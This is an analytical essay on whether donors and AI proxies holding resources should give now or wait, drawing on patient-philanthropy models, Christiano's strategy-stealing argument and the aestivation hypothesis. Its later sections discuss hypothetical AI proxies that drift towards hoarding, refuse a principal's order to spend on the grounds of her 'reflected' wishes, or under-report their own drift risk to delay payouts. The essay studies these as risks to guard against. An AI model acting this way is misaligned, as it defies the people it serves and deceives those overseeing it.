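Manifund's other main objection is that by the time MacAskill's donor spends her money, people may have lost control of events. He suggests that she could let an aligned AI system, one that reliably pursues the aims people intend it to have, run her foundation. Carol N answers that waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. Carol N would rather spend while people still have power, and use today's AI systems for good causes while people can still control them.

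This is a strong objection to saving for alignment research. If a donor can safely trust an AI system with her foundation, somebody has already solved much of the problem she was saving to solve, and if she can't, the plan fails. The objection is weaker against saving for the other projects on MacAskill's list, such as defences against disease or wider access to AI advice, because people would still need those after solving alignment.

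Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was harsher in a passage that Denkenberger quoted. He calls MacAskill's view "bonkers" and thinks that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend charitable money as fast as possible to make it go well. He argues that by the time a donor has made her fortune, either everyone will be dead, humanity will have lost control, or things will be going well, with money abundant and the best chances to influence events already past. He adds that investing in AI may speed up what she is worried about. He does not object to hedging against different futures or to saving for one's own use.

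These outcomes don't include the case MacAskill cares about, a period in which AI systems can do most research but nobody yet knows how things will turn out. If that period lasts two years and anyone can buy AI labour, saved money could be very useful. If it lasts two months, or the AI companies keep their best systems for themselves, Mowshowitz is close to right. Denkenberger complained that MacAskill hardly mentions risk in the podcast. This omission matters because, even on MacAskill's view, a donor loses everything she saved if disaster comes first.

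### Why small donors get different advice

MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. The simplest reason is that they don't run out of good projects. If the best opportunities today can use $300 million a year, a donor with $20 billion can fund all of them for three years and still have 95% of her money. A donor with $100,000 can give it all to the best single project she knows. The small donor might still wait if she expected a hundredfold return, but if large donors follow MacAskill's advice, there will be plenty of money for the intelligence explosion without hers.

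Small donors can also do things that large ones can't. US law limits direct gifts to a candidate for Congress to $7,000 per donor in each election cycle, so a campaign may gain more from a thousand small donors than from one billionaire. Groups that test or criticise AI companies need donors who have no stake in those companies, but much of the new money comes from people who have one. A donor who saves by buying AI shares acquires the same conflict of interest, because a law that slowed AI would shrink her charitable budget.

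Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise had given away half of their income since 2014, and in 2025, before the dispute began, they drew on their savings to give 81%. Kaufman thinks this is a critical window for preventing disasters from very powerful AI. He also expects people who have made money in the AI boom to start giving soon, so early donations can help organisations get ready to use that money. The 81% came to fewer dollars than the couple used to give, because Kaufman earns less helping to build an early warning system for engineered pandemics than he did at a large technology company.

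Kaufman checked that the couple would have enough to live on if he turns out to be wrong about AI. Their wealth grew by 18% after inflation despite their large donations, because their shares rose. More savings would improve their lives only in a future that stays roughly normal, which he considers less and less likely. His position is compatible with MacAskill's, because Kaufman was deciding between charity and his own savings, while MacAskill's donor has already decided to give the money away.

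### Survival, or a better future

Much of the dispute is about unknown facts: how far AI shares will rise, how much the newcomers will give and to what, how long an intelligence explosion would last, and whether charities can learn faster with AI help. Carol N traces another part to a disagreement about what makes the future valuable. According to Carol N, MacAskill thinks that even if humanity survives, some possible futures are vastly better than others, so steering towards the best ones matters far more than preventing extinction. Carol N calls this the "narrow target" view.

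A rough calculation shows that the choice between improving humanity's odds of survival and improving the quality of its future depends on how good the average surviving future would be. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the average future in which it survives is worth 10% of the best possible one, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to the expected value of the future. Raising the average quality from 10% to 11% adds 0.8 points. If the average surviving future were worth 90% of the best, the two changes would be worth about the same, at 0.9 and 0.8 points. Someone who believes that nearly any free and prosperous world is close to the best possible will therefore care most about survival. How close such a world comes to the best is partly a moral question, which better forecasts of AI can't answer.

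The two aims also differ in timing. Money for preventing a catastrophe has to arrive before the catastrophe, and much of the danger may come early in an intelligence explosion. Money for improving the long-run future might do more later, once donors can see which decisions are still open. In October 2026, MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed this second aim in Forethought's conversation *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*. They covered problems that would remain even if AI never seized power, and why rich donors should consider handing much of their giving to other people.

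The narrow target view justifies saving only if the donor also believes that the important decisions will still be open during the intelligence explosion and that her money will be able to influence them. If she thinks the 2028 election, or the rules AI companies are writing now, will largely determine who makes those decisions, she has as much reason as Mowshowitz to spend early.

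## What the models imply for AI systems that hold resources for people

Some donors would eventually hand their foundations to an AI system, but an AI proxy could start work much earlier. It could gather money, computing power and other flexible resources for a principal who hasn't decided what she wants them for. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) is the best-known defence of this plan. Christiano assumes that if an AI system with unintended aims finds a good way to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources and aligned AI can follow a matching plan and gain about as much flexible influence. They can decide later how to use it.

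The name comes from board games. In some games the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy themselves. In Christiano's version, the players compete for the world's resources. If people with aligned AI start with 99% of the world's computers, land and factories, and can copy every good move their rivals make, they should end up with about 99% of the long-run influence.

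The principal can therefore give her proxy a very general instruction, such as Christiano's "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". In the comments on the post, Wei Dai objected that Christiano's "assumption" is really a goal to work towards, and one worth pursuing only if flexible influence would get people most of what they really want. When a patient funder stops investing, she likewise has to ask whether the resources she has built up can get her most of what she really wants.

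### When resources don't turn into ends

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and several concern the step from having resources to using them well. AI systems and institutions are easier to build for aims whose results people can check. Anyone can check a fund's balance, but it is hard to tell whether a grant did much good, as GiveWell's large revisions show. A proxy might therefore be excellent at gathering money but mediocre at spending it, and its principal would find out only when the wait was over.

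Some goals also have to be chosen by living people. A principal who wants her grandchildren to decide freely what the family fund is for can't write down their choice today. The grandchildren have to stay alive, sane and in touch with the world, and protecting them could be expensive during a serious conflict. A rival AI system with a fixed goal doesn't have this expense. If protection costs 1% of the fund a year and the rival earns the same return, her fund will shrink by about 40% relative to the rival's over 50 years. Small funds would lose the largest share, because $10 million a year is 1% of a $1 billion fund but only 0.01% of a $100 billion one.

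People may also care less about the distant future than AI systems do. Christiano expected people to lose some influence once because of this, but he did not expect it to change how the contest works afterwards. Dai thought this too dismissive, since much of the future's value could be lost that one time. In Trammell's model, people would be the impatient funders, who spend first and leave spending in later years to others.

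Dai's broadest objection is that copying a rival's moves protects a player only if one side's loss is always the other's gain. Dai imagines a careful party and a selfish one competing for control. The careful party values its own victory at 3, the other's victory at 2 and a disaster that ruins both at 0. The selfish party values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. The careful party moves first. Each can pass, surrender, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of disaster. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

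If the careful party passes, the selfish one will press the button, because a 60% chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and an even chance of 3 is worth only 1.5. Passing therefore gives the careful party a 60% chance of 2, worth 1.2. For the careful party, pressing the button is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so it surrenders. Both parties have the same moves, but the careful one can't be indifferent to disaster as the selfish one is.

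Defenders of the assumption reply that once people can align AI reliably, the long-run contest is mostly over matter and energy, whose total is nearly fixed. Dai answers with an example of a race into space, in which two parties each own half of one galaxy and divide a second in proportion to what each spends on reaching it. Each does best to spend half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy evenly, and each ends up with three-quarters of a galaxy instead of the whole one it would have had if they had agreed not to race. Others doubt that a race would use up so much, because a ship already close to the speed of light gains little by going faster.

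### Absolute wealth and a share of the world

In Dai's space race, each party keeps half, so the assumption holds for shares, but both lose a quarter of what they could have had. How much this loss matters depends on the principal's goals. Curing a disease or living comfortably depends on how much she has, while influence over a country's laws or over which religion spreads depends on how much she has compared with everyone else.

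For an end of the first kind, waiting is better than spending now as long as r − c is greater than δ. For the second kind, the cost rises as fast as other people's wealth, so r − c is the growth rate of her fund minus that of everyone else's wealth. If the strategy-stealing assumption holds exactly, that difference is zero, and any risk of loss makes waiting worse than spending now unless she expects to learn something or to reach a more influential time.

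Suppose she owns 1% of the world's resources. At a δ of 0.5%, her expected share after 50 years is 0.78%, so she breaks even if what she learns in the meantime makes each dollar 1.3 times as useful. At 2.5%, her expected share is 0.29% and the break-even figure is 3.5 times.

The two kinds of goal also call for different investments. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who cares about her place in the future distribution, and isn't yet among the richest, to start early and take unusually large risks. They say she will probably go bust, but has no hope of catching up otherwise. This is poor advice for a principal who wants to cure a disease, because a fund that goes bust has no money left to spend on a cure.

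Trammell and Patel add that if everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, nearly all wealth eventually belongs to those who come close to maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth. This corresponds to setting η to 1 in Merton's formula. A proxy that sets η to 2 takes half as much risk, and its share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero in the long run.

### What changes when a proxy holds the fund

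Economists built the models of patient giving for human donors, and no AI proxy has run a fund for thirty years. Applying the models to AI proxies therefore means extrapolating from human funds, and the figures below are illustrations.

**Return.** Trammell and Patel expect that everyone with the same budget for investment advice will get equally good advice from AI, so skill won't make one proxy's returns higher than another's. The size of the principal's fund may, because some of the fastest-growing investments are open only to large private investors, and a small principal's proxy can't buy them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

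**Cost growth.** In 2026 Trammell told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in a highly automated economy one robot might become 100 robots within a year. Measured in robots, that is a return of about 10,000%. But if the price of a robot falls by 99% relative to a ballet ticket over the same year, the investor can buy only as many tickets as before. c could be far below zero for goods that machines can make, and close to r for human company and performance. A principal who hasn't chosen her goals doesn't know which value of c applies.

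**Expropriation.** Trammell and Patel argue that automation makes capital harder to tax, because an investor can move it by putting new investment elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries and one raises its tax. If she sends all new investment to the other, she needs about a decade to hold twice as much there as in the first at a 5% return, but less than a year at 100%. Proxies could do this without being asked. Governments have a strong reason to respond with a common tax on capital, and Trammell and Patel think voters will find it easier to accept high taxes on wealth that nobody worked for.

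An AI proxy also carries risks that a trust doesn't. The company that runs the model may withdraw it, or a court may order the company to hand over control. Thousands of principals who use the same model would share these risks, much as the waqfs in one region shared the risk of conquest. Spreading money among several proxies therefore gives little protection if they all use the same model.

**Drift.** A proxy may have the wrong aims from the start or acquire them later. The first risk doesn't belong in δ, because the principal takes it only once. If there is a 20% chance that her proxy was never loyal, waiting has to make her money 25% more useful to break even. If waiting otherwise gains 1% a year, that takes about 22 years, so she should either give now or plan to wait longer than that.

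Aims acquired later do belong in δ. If the developer replaces the model every year, and each replacement has a 2% chance of bringing in different aims, δ rises by two percentage points. The principal could keep the old version, but it may then earn less than its rivals, and a point of lost return is exactly as bad for her as a point of added drift. Trammell and Patel note that it may be much easier to make an AI system commit to a policy than to make a person do so. That would reduce drift, but it would also bring the rigidity that left Mullanphy's trust looking for emigrants who no longer came.

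A board of AI trustees may protect a fund less well than a human board, because five copies of one model that see the same evidence will tend to vote alike. If each copy has a 20% chance of backing a harmful change and they always agree, the change passes 20% of the time, whatever majority the rules require.

An AI proxy could help its principal work out what she wants by explaining arguments and modelling consequences. If this makes thinking quick and easy, she will learn most of what she can within a few years and lose her best reason for waiting to spend. She will still have to wait to learn some things, such as how a new institution behaves.

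Other people will have AI proxies too, and those proxies may be more patient than the people they serve. If so, there will be fewer of the impatient spenders that Trammell's patient funder relies on.

### Three rules for one proxy

Suppose the principal's proxy holds 1% of the money available for a cause, and the holders of the rest discount the future at 4% a year. Without drift, her own discount rate, δ, is 0.5% a year. The table shows the result of the linear rule, the steady spending rate and the switching date as drift increases.

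| Drift per year | δ | Linear rule, r − c = 3% | Spending rate if she were the only funder, η = 1 | Switching date, η = 1 | Good done by a dollar at that date, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | Hold | 0.5% | 167 years | 340 times |
| 1 point | 1.5% | Hold | 1.5% | 140 years | 33 times |
| 2 points | 2.5% | Hold | 2.5% | 127 years | 6.7 times |
| 3 points | 3.5% | Give | 3.5% | 118 years | 1.8 times |
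| 4 points | 4.5% | Give | 4.5% | Gives first, within months | |

Adding two percentage points of drift brings the switching date forward by only 40 years, but it cuts the gain from waiting to about a fiftieth. It also lowers the chance that the money reaches that date with its purpose intact from 43% to 4%. A principal who looked only at the switching date would badly underestimate how much drift matters.

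When drift reaches four points, her δ passes 4% and she becomes the impatient party. She should then spend everything in about three months and leave the later years to the others. The advice jumps from waiting over a century to giving at once, but the two choices do almost equal good near that point.

In the row with three points of drift, the linear rule and the switching date give different answers because the linear rule leaves out what other parties spend. In Trammell's model, their spending falls by 1% a year when r − c is 3%, so each remaining dollar becomes 1% more valuable every year. That gain is slightly larger than what she loses by holding on to the money.

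The switching date is the least reliable of the three for a proxy because it applies only to a cause that all the parties share, such as preventing a war. In the contest Christiano describes, the other parties are rivals who spend on their own goals, and their spending does not advance the goals of the person the proxy represents. She is the only funder of her private goals, so the steady rate applies to them.

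The 167-year wait also assumes that everyone earns the same return. If her proxy earned one percentage point a year less than the others, perhaps because it was too small for the best investments, she should wait about 222 years. If the gap were more than 3.5 points, she should give at once. If the other parties' proxies were more patient, discounting at 1% instead of 4%, she would have to wait about 530 years, and a dollar would then do only 14 times as much good as it would today.

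The model suits an automated economy better than present-day charity in two respects. Its assumption of fixed budgets fits badly today because other donors keep adding money from their wages, but if AI did all the work there would be no wages to add. And at η = 1 the return drops out of the formula, so even large swings in growth wouldn't change the date to start spending, provided they affected every fund equally. The model is therefore a fair guide to who should spend first, but its figure of 127 years isn't reliable enough to write into a contract.

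### Who decides when to stop

A proxy that works for a living principal could stop when she tells it to. Christiano and Dai disagreed about how far a corrigible AI system, one that lets people correct it and stays under their control, should obey. Dai argued that a proxy which follows its principal's present wishes will also act on her mistakes, and will lose to rivals that don't make them. Christiano replied that he meant the wishes she would have on reflection. She may want the proxy to gather resources that will help her even if she can't tell which ones those are.

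The commenter riceissa pointed out that people change their minds when they reflect, so a proxy that follows a principal's reflected wishes will often displease the actual principal. Christiano thought an AI system that understood people well would be right on average when it chose not to defer.

The principal should keep the decision about when to stop investing, even if the proxy is right on average. Suppose she says "spend it now", and the proxy refuses because it predicts that on reflection she would rather wait another twenty years. A loyal proxy and one that had drifted towards hoarding would both give that reason. When c rises slowly, stopping a few years too early loses little, whereas a proxy that won't stop can lose everything.

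Even if most proxies are loyal, the disloyal ones may end up with most of the money. Suppose all proxies start with equal funds and earn the same return, but nine in ten pay out 4% of their funds each year and the rest never pay out anything. Each principal has only a 10% chance of having a proxy that never pays out. After a century, though, those proxies will control more than 85% of the remaining money, and they will never use it for anyone.

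Patel argued similarly in the 2026 interview that firms and AI systems that grow will become more common than those that don't, so agents that want unlimited resources may come to dominate. The economist Alex Imas answered that rich industrialists have usually wanted admiration as well, and built libraries. Trammell thought that people who want to accumulate without limit already exist, but haven't taken over the economy because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. A proxy that outlives its principal and keeps following instructions removes both checks.

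Training could create such a proxy unintentionally. Developers may be tempted to reward a system when a fund grows, because growth is easy to measure, but then every payout would lower its score. The sponsors of donor-advised funds already have a mild version of this incentive to avoid payouts. To get a proxy that willingly stops investing, developers would have to reward it for spending well, which is harder to check.

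The principal may also be slow to stop investing. Trammell and Patel point out that when all income comes from capital, a family that spends its fortune can never earn it back. That gives her a defensible reason to put off the decision to spend every year. Bradach's donors also put it off, but without a defensible reason.

A scheduled review can help with both problems if its default is to spend. Every five years, for example, the money would go to recipients she has already named unless she renews the arrangement, so the fund would pay out if she had died or lost interest. Between reviews, the proxy could buy and sell investments but could not give anything away or move money out of reach.

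Suppose such reviews catch three out of four cases of drift before any money is lost. Two percentage points of drift then add only half a point to δ, raising it to 1%. In the shared-cause example, a dollar at the switching date would do about 90 times as much good as today, instead of 6.7 times. But someone other than the proxy has to carry out the review, and a second copy of the same model would probably miss the same faults.

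Between reviews, written triggers can determine when spending starts. One candidate is Trammell's rule, which is to start spending when others' spending on the cause falls to δ times the size of the fund. It suits this purpose because an outsider can look up both amounts. For a fund that acts alone, the trigger could be that r − c stays below δ for three years, so that a brief dip doesn't set it off. The principal should choose δ, because a proxy that reports its own risk of drift can delay spending by reporting a low risk.

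Small regular payouts would also show whether the proxy can spend at all. Paying out 0.2% of the fund a year, about what the Patient Philanthropy Fund gave in 2025, leaves the fund about 10% smaller after 50 years than it would otherwise be. But it also gives the principal dozens of examples of how her proxy spends money.

Governments could also impose a stopping rule. Trammell and Patel suggest requiring individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must, to keep the thriftiest from outgrowing everyone else. The rate would have to be far above the foundations' 5%. If investments returned 30% a year, a fund that paid out 5% would still grow by more than 20%.

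### Waiting for the universe to cool

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) proposed in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that we may see no aliens because they are waiting more than a trillion years for the universe to cool. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. Even a computer designed to erase almost nothing must sometimes erase bits to correct errors. As the universe expands, it cools from about 3 degrees above absolute zero today to a minimum of about 3 × 10^−30 degrees in 1.4 trillion years. Energy saved until then would allow about 10^30 times as many erasures.

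By that estimate, Earth's mass could power more computation than the observable universe could now, if it were converted to energy at the end of the wait. An early civilisation might therefore collect matter, shut down and sleep until the universe was cold. The hypothesis is named after aestivation, the biological term for sleeping through a hot summer.

The civilisation would act like a proxy that gathers resources before deciding how to use them. Sandberg and colleagues assume that almost any goal benefits from more computation, and they suggest that a civilisation unsure of its values could leave room for several sets of values.

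In the terms of the steady models, c is only slightly negative. A 10^30-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years is growth of less than one part in ten billion per year. By the linear rule, the civilisation should wait only if its yearly chance of losing everything is smaller than that. The 0.5% that Dickens guessed for human institutions is at least 50 million times too high for waiting to be worthwhile.

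Sandberg and colleagues expect a mature civilisation to have removed nearly all such risks, and say that waiting would not try the sleepers' patience because they would hardly notice the delay. But sleeping doesn't prevent theft. The hypothesis assumes a civilisation that has already won the contest that strategy-stealing is about, and that can hold its territory and settle its internal disputes.

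This wait ends when the temperature reaches its floor, because waiting longer gains nothing. The paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge therefore doesn't arise. The civilisation should still spend slowly, because computing fast warms it up. If it uses energy 10,000 times more slowly, it gets ten times as much computation from the same store. That corresponds to an η of 0.25, and with no further growth the steady formula gives a spending rate of four times the yearly risk of loss.

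Robin Hanson, a leading advocate of waiting, helped to write the rebuttal to the aestivation hypothesis. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that erasing one bit of error uses up one bit of order, or negentropy, at any temperature. Negentropy is abundant today, wherever something hot is near something cold. A civilisation can run an engine between the two and move the disorder from its computers into the colder one instead of into the sky, and it can do this now without losing anything later.

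The factor of 10^30 came from measuring the savings in units of energy, which isn't what computing ultimately uses up. A proxy that measures its principal's wealth in dollars or robots could make the same mistake if she turns out to want something else.

Bennett and colleagues find a reason to wait only after a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every temperature difference within it. It can then gain only from the temperature difference between its own store and the cooling sky. If the store is ten times as hot as the sky, using the difference at once yields 6.7 units of erasure. If the civilisation waits until the store is a hundred times as hot as the sky, it gets 94 units. Using the difference gradually as the sky cools adds almost nothing to the first 6.7 units. Bennett and colleagues also doubt that the gain from waiting would survive a more realistic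 model of the expanding universe, since insulation has limits and a store that leaks heat for long enough ends up as cold as the sky.
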